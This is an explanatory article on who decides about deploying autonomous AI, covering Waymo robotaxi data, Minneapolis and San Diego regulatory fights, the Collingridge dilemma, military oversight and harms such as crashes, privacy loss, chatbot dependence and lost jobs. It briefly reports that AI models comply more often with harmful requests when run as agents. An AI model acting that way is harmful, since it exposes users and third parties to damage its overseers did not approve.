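# Public deliberation and oversight of autonomous AI deployment

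## Autonomous AI and why the public has a say in it

Autonomous AI is artificial intelligence that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. A program that reads an email, answers it and pays the attached invoice is autonomous, but one that only flags a suspicious email for its owner to delete is not. Over the past few years, autonomous systems have come into use on public roads and in offices and homes, generally faster than legislatures pass laws, and people now argue over who may permit them and on what terms. The underlying problem, which is older than AI, is how a society can steer an invention while it still knows little about what the invention will do.

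### Three examples

The driverless taxi is the easiest case to picture. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, carries passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel; software chooses the speed, the lane and when to brake. The service had reached 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 rides in California that month, based on the state regulator's data. Waymo's remote staff still help the cars, and did so 161,824 times in the third quarter of the year, about four times for every hundred rides.

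An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and acts for a user. The user states a goal in ordinary words, and the software breaks it into steps, opens a browser or a payment account, checks the result and picks the next step. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, describes an early agent, OpenAI's Operator, which could book holidays, fill in forms and complete purchases. Agents have since become common, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* finds that their makers generally lack standard safety practices. The related phrase "agentic AI" usually means something larger. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* uses it for several coordinated agents that divide up a task and pursue it over a long period.

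The third example is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, working alone for hours. When asked to rewrite a company's billing software, it writes code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. A person may look only at the finished product. By late 2026 the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by over 100 experts, points out that the more a system does by itself, the harder it is for people to step in before a failure does harm.

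Autonomy comes in degrees. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sorts agents into levels and concludes that risks to people rise as users give up control. Accepting that conclusion doesn't require accepting the ban in the title. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) explains that engineers call a system autonomous when it runs without a prompt at each step, whereas philosophers since Kant have used the word for a being that can give itself moral law and answer for what it does. No current AI system does that. When a company blames an accident on its system's "autonomous behavior", it draws attention away from the people who set the permissions, designed the training and approved the launch.

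### From building a system to overseeing it

Development is building and testing a system, and deployment is putting it to use where it affects people. The two call for separate decisions because the same model can carry different risks in different uses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that models are often more likely to comply with harmful requests when they run as agents than when they run as chatbots. Deployment can also begin before any public launch. Bengio and colleagues distinguish external deployment, to customers or the public, from internal deployment, in which a developer uses the system for its own work and outsiders know very little about it.

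People use terms such as "testing" and "audit" loosely when they discuss a deployment. Suppose a robotaxi company wants to enter a mid-sized city. The company or an outside laboratory tests the cars to find out how they behave, for instance by driving them for months with a person ready to take over. An audit checks whether the company or its cars meet a stated standard, for example whether the crash log contains every crash that the rules cover. Bengio and colleagues count internal reviews as audits, but a resident with no reason to take the company's word needs an audit in the stricter sense, done by someone independent of the maker.

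In a consultation, the city council invites comments, reads them and decides as it sees fit. In public deliberation, a group of residents hears evidence from the company, its critics and perhaps the bus drivers, argues the matter through, and reaches a view that some members did not hold at the start. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) explain the idea behind it in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, writing that good decisions come from public debate as well as from adding up preferences. Democratic oversight gives voters, their representatives and accountable agencies the power to learn about the deployment, limit it and stop it.

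A city can run an excellent deliberation and have no legal power to act on the result. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) records a common complaint that public engagement with science stays at the margins while others make the key commitments elsewhere, often earlier.

### Why the buyer's consent is not enough

Unlike the passenger who orders a driverless taxi, the cyclist in the next lane has not agreed to share the road with it. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. By Hubbard's figures, 47.9% of those miles, or roughly 16 million, were driven with no rider aboard, so everyone near the car was a bystander.

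Software also affects people who don't use it. Someone who gives an agent access to an inbox also gives it access to other people's emails. When an employer buys a system, staff may have to work alongside it or may lose their jobs. Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Models also run in data centres, which share the grid with nearby households whether or not those households use AI. *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026) cites International Energy Agency figures showing that data centres' electricity demand rose 17% in 2025, against 3% for electricity demand overall.

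In *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016), Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, observes that the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate, concrete and private, while its harms tend to be delayed, diffuse and collective. A contract between buyer and seller reflects the benefits well but can leave out most of the harms.

This argument supports giving people a say when they bear burdens they did not choose, and a stronger say where those burdens are large or hard to escape. It does not justify a public hearing on every new product, even though almost every product affects third parties somehow. Bystanders may also benefit, for example if driverless cars crash less often than human drivers do. The argument does not settle who counts as affected or how to bring them in, and Genus and Stirling find the same gap in the classic work on the subject. Daly offers a procedure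 for public bodies. Before signing an AI contract, an agency or school board would publish a plain account of what data the system needs, who may use the data and who can suspend the system. It would then take questions and explain which concerns changed the agreement.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

How often autonomous cars hit something is a question of fact, and California has partial data on it. Waymo reported 201 collisions in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, down from 291 collisions in the previous quarter. Whether that rate is acceptable in exchange for a safe ride home at midnight is a question of value, which can't be settled by counting collisions. Two people may agree on every number and still disagree because one cares more about a blind passenger's freedom and the other about a taxi driver's living.

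Engineers and statisticians are more likely than others to be right about failure rates, but not about which risks a town should accept in return for which benefits. The people who will live with that decision have as good a claim to make it as anyone, provided they can judge such matters well, a question that research can help answer.

In practice, facts and value judgements are hard to separate. The Californian figure includes any contact, however minor, and a count of injuries would give a different result. A rate per mile also makes a fleet look safer if it adds empty miles, which is presumably why Hubbard checked the rate per ride as well (it fell by roughly 29%). Choosing a measure therefore involves a small judgement about what matters. Experts can also get the facts wrong. Genus and Stirling give the example of Kehoe, the leading scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s,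 whose findings led to a wrong threshold for safe exposure. The risk grows when a few specialists dominate a field, so the public has an interest in who supplies the facts and who pays for them.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge gave the timing problem its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains that a society can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if it knows that they exist or will come and is able to change the technology. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Collingridge wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025). By the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive.

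Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered its design or use, but nobody could have foreseen the smog, the leaded petrol or the effect on social life. Decades later the effects were obvious, but other technologies had grown up around the car, so changing it meant changing them too. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Parson adds that change is also politically hard by then, because many people have a stake in keeping things as they are.

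Collingridge thought it futile to try to improve forecasting and focused instead on keeping decisions easy to change. He argued that a good decision under ignorance is "corrigible", meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and correct it at little cost. Genus and Stirling list the signs that a decision will be hard to correct, which are long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. All of these apply to a new data centre, but none apply to a speed cap in a robotaxi's software.

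Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that deciding how much to spend on it requires some idea of how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge says nobody has. In 1908, for example, nobody could have put a price on monitoring air pollution. Croy's answer is that ignorance is never so complete. Prediction is possible to varying degrees, and while little is known it makes sense to pursue several options, including some that are easy to reverse. This seems right, and it makes the dilemma a question to ask in each case rather than proof that we are helpless.

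Parson finds that societies have historically controlled technological risk fairly well where the harm works through a familiar mechanism, even if the machine is new, and where designers build in many layers of precaution, as in civil aviation. Societies have struggled where the mechanism of harm was new, where the outcome depended on how people reacted, and where the technology was hard to define, as Parson considers AI to be. By these criteria, driverless taxis are easier to control than personal agents, because collisions are a familiar kind of harm, while a personal agent's effects depend heavily on what users, sellers and fraudsters do with it. Frontier models are harder still, because they have no single use to assess.

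### What fast progress does to the dilemma

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) defines what lawyers call the "pacing problem" as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. Rapid gains in AI capability affect the two halves of Collingridge's dilemma differently.

The effects of AI systems are becoming harder to foresee. Bengio and colleagues report that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. The length of task that models can complete is doubling in a matter of months, so even a sound study of one model may be out of date when it is published, because the model's successor is already in use. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early may lock in a measure that does not work, but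 waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed to harm.

The effect on control is more mixed. People have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer, and each firm that reorganizes its work around a system makes that system harder to withdraw. *The Moral Check* (2026) adds that breakthroughs are reaching commercial use faster and faster, while institutions deliberate at much the same speed as before. When a developer publishes a model's trained parameters for anyone to download, nobody can recall them. Yet a company that runs its software centrally can change it quickly. Waymo took its cars off the freeways for more than two months in 2026, which required no changes to the roads. AI may therefore become entrenched less through its code than through the habits, contracts and buildings around it. But a city may be unable to make a company pause, even if the company could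 do so itself. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) supplies a useful test: oversight amounts to control only if information arrives while intervention can still change the outcome.

### The case against public control

Many people doubt that the public should deliberate on or oversee the deployment of autonomous AI. They argue that most innovations mainly bring benefits, which is why people buy them. In their view, letting many groups object delays those benefits, and the delay harms people too, though they are harder to see. They add that if a product is faulty, customers leave and injured people sue.

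Some of this is well founded. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that new technologies are subject to oversight even without special rules, because courts apply existing tort, contract and criminal law to them. It gives the example of Robert Morris, who was prosecuted after his self-copying program spread across the early internet in 1988. Croy accepts that an urgent problem, such as the search for a cure for AIDS, can justify a faster and less flexible path.

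The argument is weaker for harms that customers do not bear and courts cannot trace. Riders who dislike a driverless car service can stop using it, but cyclists who share the road with its cars have no business to withdraw. A lawsuit needs an actor, a duty and a link from breach to injury. Medsker and Virmani argue that AI agents make all of these harder to establish, because their actions arise from training data, objectives, design choices and live inputs that no one person fully controls. Courts can handle a dented parked car well enough, but not a slow loss of entry-level jobs. They also mostly act after the damage is done, which is tolerable when someone can repair it. Public control need not mean a long wait before deployment begins, since Collingridge himself favours small steps that a society can reverse.

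### The order of the work

The tasks involved in making or judging such a decision fall into a rough order. It makes sense to find out first who has the power to decide, since advice to a body that cannot act achieves nothing. The next task is to identify the likely harms to people and communities, and then to the environment, because nobody can sensibly set a level of acceptable risk without knowing who would bear which harms. Setting that level is largely a question of values, so it calls for a representative public. That public needs facts, many of which are held by companies, so the next task is to get information about systems that outsiders cannot inspect. The system can then be tested and released in stages, with someone monitoring the results. After that, the same bodies have to decide again, because the system they approved will have changed.

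## Finding out who has the power to decide

In most countries no single office approves autonomous AI. Power over a deployment comes from laws that legislators wrote for other purposes, such as roads, land use, public contracts and defence, and each law names its own decision-maker. The practical way to find that decision-maker is to list what the system needs before it can operate. A driverless taxi needs public roads, a data centre needs land, and a school's tutoring agent needs a contract with the school board. Whoever can withhold one of these can block the deployment, and can usually also approve it with conditions.

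### Six powers and their holders

American law divides the main powers roughly as follows.

| Power | Usual holder | When the holder can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Road permits | State transport or motor vehicle agency | Before testing, before driverless service, and later by suspending the permit |
| Zoning | City or county | Before construction |
| Public purchasing | The agency, council or school board that signs the contract | Before signing and at renewal |
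| Product law | Federal safety regulators; courts, when injured people sue | Mostly after sale |
| Business licensing | The state, or a city where state law allows it | Before opening and at each renewal |
| Export and security powers | The federal executive | At almost any stage, sometimes with little public explanation |

Zoning covers buildings, not software, so agents running on servers elsewhere may still be widely used in a city that turns away a data centre. Power within a city can also be split between the mayor and the council. In November 2026, for example, the mayor of Minneapolis vetoed a council ordinance restricting new data centres, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis mayor vetoes council's data center ordinance* (2026).

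American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the regulator orders a recall if a defect appears, so enforcement under product law comes after the vehicles are on the road. Frank Douma, a transport policy specialist quoted in The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Driverless taxis in Minneapolis* (2025), explained that the federal government generally regulates the vehicle and the states regulate the driver. This division is less clear when the vehicle drives itself.

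Most of the table does not apply to a personal AI agent, which needs no road, building permit or trade licence. A city can set terms for the agents its own departments buy, but not for the ones its residents install. Consumer-protection law and lawsuits are the main checks on residents' agents.

Two clauses in a statute usually settle who decides. One names the body that must authorise the activity. The other, if there is one, is a pre-emption clause, which stops lower levels of government from making their own rules. Minnesota's House File 3513, a 2026 bill summarised in *Bill Summary H.F. 3513* (Burress, 2026), has both. A company would need authorisation from the state transport department to run a driverless car, and would have to file a plan for dealing with first responders and carry at least $1 million in liability cover. Section 17 would stop cities from adding requirements or imposing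 licences, permits or fees, with an exception for airports. Under the bill, a worried Minneapolis resident would therefore do better to write to the transport department than to the city council.

### Minneapolis

The bill did not pass, and Minneapolis had to work out what powers it had. Waymo began mapping the city's streets with human drivers in November 2025. Council member Wonsley (2025) complained in the newsletter *Ward 2 Updates* that the company had told the mayor's office a week earlier, but nobody had told the council or the public. Axios' *Waymo debuts in Minneapolis* (2025) reported that Waymo had recently hired several state lobbyists, which suggests the company thought the decision would be made at the state level.

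In the spring of 2026, Minnesota lawmakers of both parties agreed that the state needed rules for self-driving cars but disagreed on what they should be. A rival to House File 3513 would have created a state permit and an advisory board, and required a human operator in the car for the time being. KAXE's *Self-driving car regulations stall in Minnesota House committee* (2026) reports that the rival bill stalled in March. Progressives on the city council then wrote their own ordinance. From October 2027, it would require companies to hold a city licence and pay a "human monitor", a licensed driver earning at least the minimum wage, to sit in the driver's seat.

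MPR News' *Minneapolis residents weigh in on driverless taxi regulations* (2026) describes the council's public hearing on 22 September. Abdurshad Mohammed, who drives for Uber and Lyft, said that the work paid for his family's rent and groceries and that he feared driverless cars would replace drivers. Justin Salisbury, who is blind, said that drivers sometimes cancel on him suddenly and that he might choose a driverless car instead. Some speakers cited data indicating that driverless cars are safer than human drivers. Phoenix Stremski, who uses her Tesla's automated features most of the time, said the car had tried to drive her into a 15-foot ditch during road construction season. Robin Wonsley, who co-wrote the ordinance, cited incidents in other cities in which Waymo cars had blocked first responders and passed stopped school buses. She said the 2027 start date left time to adjust the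 rules as evidence came in. City staff were due to report in October on safety and job losses.

None of this testimony could settle whether the city had the authority to act. Minnesota's traffic laws do not mention driverless cars, and they mostly assume a driver who can answer for a crash or a police stop. Some council members took this to mean that companies such as Waymo could launch whenever they liked. State senator Scott Dibble, who was drafting statewide legislation, took it to mean that driverless cars could not operate at all, in which case Waymo's service was already unlawful and the legislature would have to change the law to allow it. MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether local governments could regulate the cars in either case.

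The council went ahead with the ordinance, which cleared committee by 7 votes to 4 on 29 September, with two members absent, and passed the full council on 1 October. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it and explained the decision on television the next day (Longworth, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*, 2026). He objected that requiring a driver in a driverless car makes no sense (KYMA, *Minneapolis Mayor vetoes new robotaxi rules*, 2026). Frey wanted the state to take the lead, and his spokesperson had already called the ordinance "a back door ban" and said it would provoke the state into pre-empting the city.

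Calling the ordinance a ban seems fair economically, since a robotaxi company that pays someone to sit in every car saves little on drivers. Supporters could reply that the purpose was to save drivers' jobs, and that a year's delay was hardly a ban. But the ordinance mixed a safety measure with a jobs measure, and it included no safe-driving test that a company could pass in order to remove the monitor.

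On 15 October the council tried to override the veto. It needed nine votes and got seven, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026); CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance* gives the count as 7–5. Seven votes are enough for the 13-member council to pass an ordinance, but not to override a veto. The committee vote two weeks earlier had pointed to that result. Backers have promised to try again. Neighboring St. Paul's council took a slower approach that same week, asking its planning commission to study the cars and suggest safeguards on safety, data-sharing and worker protection.

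### San Diego

San Diego's council had less power over driverless cars. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether they may use the roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. Aere (2026) reported in *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* that Waymo had its final approval for San Diego by 21 August 2026.

On 14 September, more than three weeks later, the council voted unanimously to urge state leaders to let cities decide if and how driverless cars operate. The vote followed months of news reports about robotaxis getting in the way of emergency crews, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). The vote did not change the service. *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reports that local transport officials were still asking for more control in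 November, after a ban on Waymo's use of California freeways and an incident at a San Diego trolley station.

Minneapolis held its debate at the right time, before any paying passenger had boarded, but the city's authority was doubtful. San Diego held its debate after the approval and could only make requests.

### Hearings held by a body without authority

A common failure in public oversight is holding a hearing before a body that has no power to act. Residents prepare testimony and give up an evening, but an agency in another city makes the decision. San Diego's council was open about the fact that it was making a request, so residents there had no reason to feel misled. The damage is worse when people learn afterwards that the body couldn't decide, because they may not come to the next hearing, even if it is before a body that can.

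The wording of a proposal is often the first sign that the body considering it lacks the power to decide. If a measure would "urge", "request" or "call on" someone to act, the decision remains with whoever is being asked. A binding rule will use "require" or "prohibit" and cite the law that allows it. Headlines are a poor guide to whether a measure is binding. *San Diego City Council passes resolution to regulate Waymo and autonomous vehicles* (Giraudet, 2026) describes a resolution that asks for local control but does not itself regulate anything.

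Other signs appear in public records weeks before the hearing. The company may already hold its final permit, its lobbyists may have registered with the state but not the city, or a pre-emption bill may be moving through the legislature. The quickest check is to ask the city attorney in writing, before the hearing, whether the cars would still be running the day after a no vote by the council. If they would, residents should send their evidence to the agency that issues the permit. They may still want to attend the local hearing, since a public record of complaints can put pressure on the state, but the hearing can do no more than that. In Minneapolis, residents should also ask how many votes the measure needs if the mayor opposes it.

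### Local control or uniform rules

Cities argue that they manage the streets and deal with what happens on them. Huser (2026), a government relations representative for the City of Minneapolis, opposed Section 17 of House File 3513 in a letter to the Minnesota House transport committee. He wrote that robotaxi networks offer much the same service as taxis, that cities need similar authority over them, and that licences and fees help a city keep its streets safe. Stalled cars can also block a city's firefighters.

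Local rules can also push a state into acting. In 2024 Minneapolis passed pay rules for Uber and Lyft drivers. The state then passed a law that gave drivers a 20% raise and took away all cities' power to regulate the companies' pay and other terms. In the City of Minneapolis' *Ward 2 updates*, a council member credits the city with forcing the state to act and calls the pre-emption a "historic betrayal". In the robotaxi dispute, this episode gave Frey good reason to expect that a strong ordinance would lead the state to remove the city's authority, but it also supports the view of the ordinance's backers that drivers might gain anyway.

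One argument for uniform rules is that cars cross city limits, so a taxi that needs a monitor in Minneapolis but not in the next suburb would struggle to serve an ordinary trip between them. Another is that few cities employ engineers who can judge whether software brakes in time. Local politics can also favour an organised group, such as current drivers, over scattered people who would gain from the service, such as blind passengers. Reason Foundation's *Minnesota House File 3513 strikes an appropriate balance on autonomous vehicle regulation* (2026) supported the state bill because the bill would widen access to a technology that the think tank believes improves safety.

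National rules would extend these advantages and spare companies from having to meet fifty sets of state requirements. But a mistake in a uniform rule applies everywhere at once, and there is no neighbouring city or state with a different rule that might reveal it. This is a serious drawback when regulators know as little about a technology's effects as Collingridge described.

The League of Minnesota Cities, which has 842 members, took a middle position, supporting state rules on definitions, insurance and traffic law but objecting to Section 17. Dividing authority by subject in this way seems the most defensible approach. Whether the software can drive safely is largely the same question in every city with similar roads and weather, so a state or national agency should answer it. Where the cars may wait for passengers, and how they should behave around a particular school or fire station,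 depends on the street. On this view, the Minneapolis monitor rule was weak as a local safety measure, though the jobs it was meant to protect are local.

### Security uses

When the deployer is a military or intelligence agency, the decision may stay inside a classified chain of command, with no permit to contest and no hearing to attend. In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) examine autonomous cyber weapons, which are software that can start an attack without a person approving each engagement. They found no case in which a legislature had reviewed a state's decision to authorise one before it acted. This claim is hard to verify because a secret briefing might leave no public trace, but it fits the rules they describe.

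Malik and colleagues propose that a government notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous AI system for offensive use, if the system could affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would confirm that officials had assessed whether the expected harm was proportionate, and would state the target's scope and the foreseeable side effects, but would omit the underlying secret evidence. The committee could question the technical reviewers in closed session and would then publish a redacted finding. The questioning is based on the theory that consistent answers to follow-up questions are harder for officials to fake than a form. Malik and colleagues know of no direct test of that theory.

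Few committees could lawfully receive the notice. Malik and colleagues compared oversight bodies in six countries and found that five had legal access to secret material, with India's the exception. The trouble is that a 72-hour notice concerns a particular operation that is planned or under way, and most of these bodies may not look at one:

- Britain's committee may examine an operation only if it and the prime minister agree that the matter "is not part of any ongoing intelligence or security operation".
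- Australia's may not review particular operations at all, whether past, present or proposed.
- France's may not see current operations or the government's instructions for them.
- Germany's oversees the intelligence services but not the armed forces' cyber units.

That leaves the intelligence committees of the US Congress, and only for covert action under intelligence law. The Pentagon briefs different committees on its own cyber operations every quarter, but it must give written notice of a sensitive military operation, such as one to kill or capture a particular person, within 48 hours. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend that Congress amend the quarterly briefing requirement so that it applies to each deployment. For other countries, they recommend building on Canadian law, under which a minister must give reasons to block review of an ongoing operation, and the block ends when the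 operation does.

The count of one in six rests on the researchers' reading of the statutes. Three separate runs of a language model reached the same total, but this is weak support. A larger limitation is that the proposal allows notice to be sent up to three days after authorisation, when the attack may already be over. Legislators would learn about a deployment and could perhaps restrict the next one, but the proposal would give them no power to stop the one in progress.

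A supplier can also try to limit military use through its contract. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sought assurances that the US government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to defence systems. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation by 2 votes to 1 on 25 September 2026, and that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in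 California had found a parallel designation under a different law to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

The Pentagon's position has a democratic basis, since voters elect the government and not Anthropic, and a military is vulnerable if it depends on a supplier's continuing goodwill. On the other side, any seller may refuse terms it dislikes, and where the law doesn't limit a use, the contract may be the only limit. The courts are deciding whether the government could lawfully apply the label. Congress has the power to legislate on the separate question of whether the military should use AI for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance.

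## Counting the personal and social costs

A body with the power to decide on a deployment needs to know what harms it would be asking people to bear. For each harm, a useful list includes who would bear it, how likely and how large it is, whether anyone can undo it, and what harm the alternative would cause. People often leave out the alternative. For example, one injury every few million miles by driverless cars can sound alarming to people who don't know how often human drivers injure people on the same streets.

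Entries also need to be specific enough for residents to check, dispute and later update. For example, "Robotaxis may hit cyclists more often than human drivers do, but the main independent study counted only three such crashes" is more useful than "safety concerns."

### Injuries in robotaxi crashes

Researchers have probably measured robotaxi crashes better than any other cost of autonomous AI. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with about 222 billion miles of human driving. Both sets of miles came from the urban areas of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024, and excluded freeways, where Waymo had no driverless service at the time. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, supported the study.

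Companies had to report almost any contact to the federal regulator, even a scraped undercarriage, whereas people report only about half of all crashes. The researchers therefore read the companies' accounts of 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymos. Those 64 crashes amount to 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06.

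The gap depends on the kind of crash. In the table below, from Teoh and colleagues, a ratio of 0.5 means that Waymo's cars crashed half as often per mile as human drivers. Where the range includes 1, the data can't rule out that Waymo does no better than human drivers.

| Kind of crash | Waymo crashes | Ratio to human rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Running into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
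| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06–0.40 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |
| Causing a non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |

The numbers for pedestrians and cyclists are too small to support a conclusion. Nobody died in the Waymo crashes, but that is weak evidence too. At the human rate, a fleet would average about one fatal crash in 50 million miles and could easily have none over that distance. Westword, a Denver newspaper, counted three fatal collisions involving Waymos by August 2026, none of them considered the Waymo's fault. In two of them, a human driver hit an empty Waymo from behind.

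The comparison also depends heavily on which human drivers serve as the benchmark. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues at IIHS found 1.27 injury crashes per million miles of human driving, using police reports from the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's safety page puts the figure at 7.47, almost six times as high. Waymo gave more weight to the dense streets where its cars do most of their driving and added an allowance for unreported injury crashes. Both methods are defensible, and Waymo's cars do better than human drivers on either benchmark, but a city should ask to see both.

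The injury figures are harder to interpret because the Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined this effect across all American operators of driverless cars. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes in the comparison and 66% of the human-driven ones, but the driverless share rose to 44% when the car had a passenger. Empty cars therefore explained about 42% of the gap. Having fewer people at risk is a benefit, though Teoh and colleagues note that extra traffic from robotaxis could reduce or reverse it.

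The companies also write the crash accounts that such studies depend on. Jang found that written accounts omitted the injury in at least 7.5% of crashes where the same company had reported an injury elsewhere on the form. The IIHS results apply only to Waymo, because other operators publish little or no mileage data. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey warns that the present data system could not support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

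Waymo's own studies cover more miles and find larger benefits. Waymo reports that its peer-reviewed paper, covering 56.7 million miles, found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. In September 2026 Waymo extended the analysis to 270 million miles and found 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. Insurance claims avoid some of the problems with crash reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general, and 90% fewer than drivers of newer cars. Waymo has an interest in these results, but the independent study also found a benefit, so the safety advantage is very likely real where the cars have driven.

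An average can hide an unfamiliar kind of failure. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed beneath a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet as it rolled to the kerb. A human driver would probably have stopped instead. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) reports that the victim received a settlement of roughly $10 million and that California regulators fined Cruise after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about the crash. GM closed Cruise in December 2024.

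Construction zones and places where children cross the road should each have their own entry. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), an empty Waymo struck a nine-year-old in a Santa Monica school zone in January 2026. The child had minor injuries.

### Privacy, wrongful decisions and emotional dependence

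Other personal harms are rarely measured by anything like a crash rate. A robotaxi's cameras film passers-by, and an agent may read about a user's medical appointment to book a ride to it. A privacy entry should state who appears in the data, how long the company keeps it and who else can get it. A human taxi driver also sees the passenger but usually forgets. Deleting a recording does not undo the loss of privacy if someone has already copied it.

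A wrongful decision denies someone a benefit, a job or an account they should have had. Human officials make such mistakes too, so the fair comparison is with their error rate, if anyone has measured it. Software can repeat one mistake many times before anybody notices. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used a simple automated calculation and no AI, worked out welfare debts by averaging people's annual income. In 2020 the government agreed to refund about 470,000 of those debts. A refund doesn't undo the months of worry or the missed rent, and even getting a refund depends on the person learning how the decision was made and reaching an official who can change it.

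Emotional dependence is harder still to measure. Character.AI lets people talk to AI characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida, alleging that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had become dependent on one of its chatbots and that this led to his suicide. Other families made similar allegations about their children. In November 2025 the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026 it agreed to settle with several families, including Garcia's, so no trial tested whether the chatbots caused those deaths.

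Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Futurism, 2026). Its records of users' conversations then went up for sale, and few users can have expected a bankruptcy court to help decide who would hold them. *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (TechSpot, 2026) describes the objections. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The company says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the service will continue and that user data will go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

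Emotional dependence on a chatbot could contribute to a user's death, but the likelihood is unknown. It is also unknown how users would fare without chatbots, because a lonely teenager without one might find a friend or might find nobody. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) points out that vivid reports of such deaths can make people overestimate how common they are. This is a reason to collect better figures, but it doesn't show that the harm is rare.

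### Lost work

Call centres are an early test of whether AI puts people out of work, because chatbots can do much of the job. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, puts global call-centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment has fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after not doing so in any earlier quarter since 2009.

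The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, which doesn't prove that chatbots caused it. But Revelio Labs also compared call centres with other office work in middle-income countries. The two grew together until ChatGPT appeared. Call centres then stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing, so a general slump in office work can't be the explanation.

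In those middle-income countries, half of the call-centre workers who move end up in other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% reach technical support, customer success, or software and data jobs, where median pay rises by 7% to 13%.

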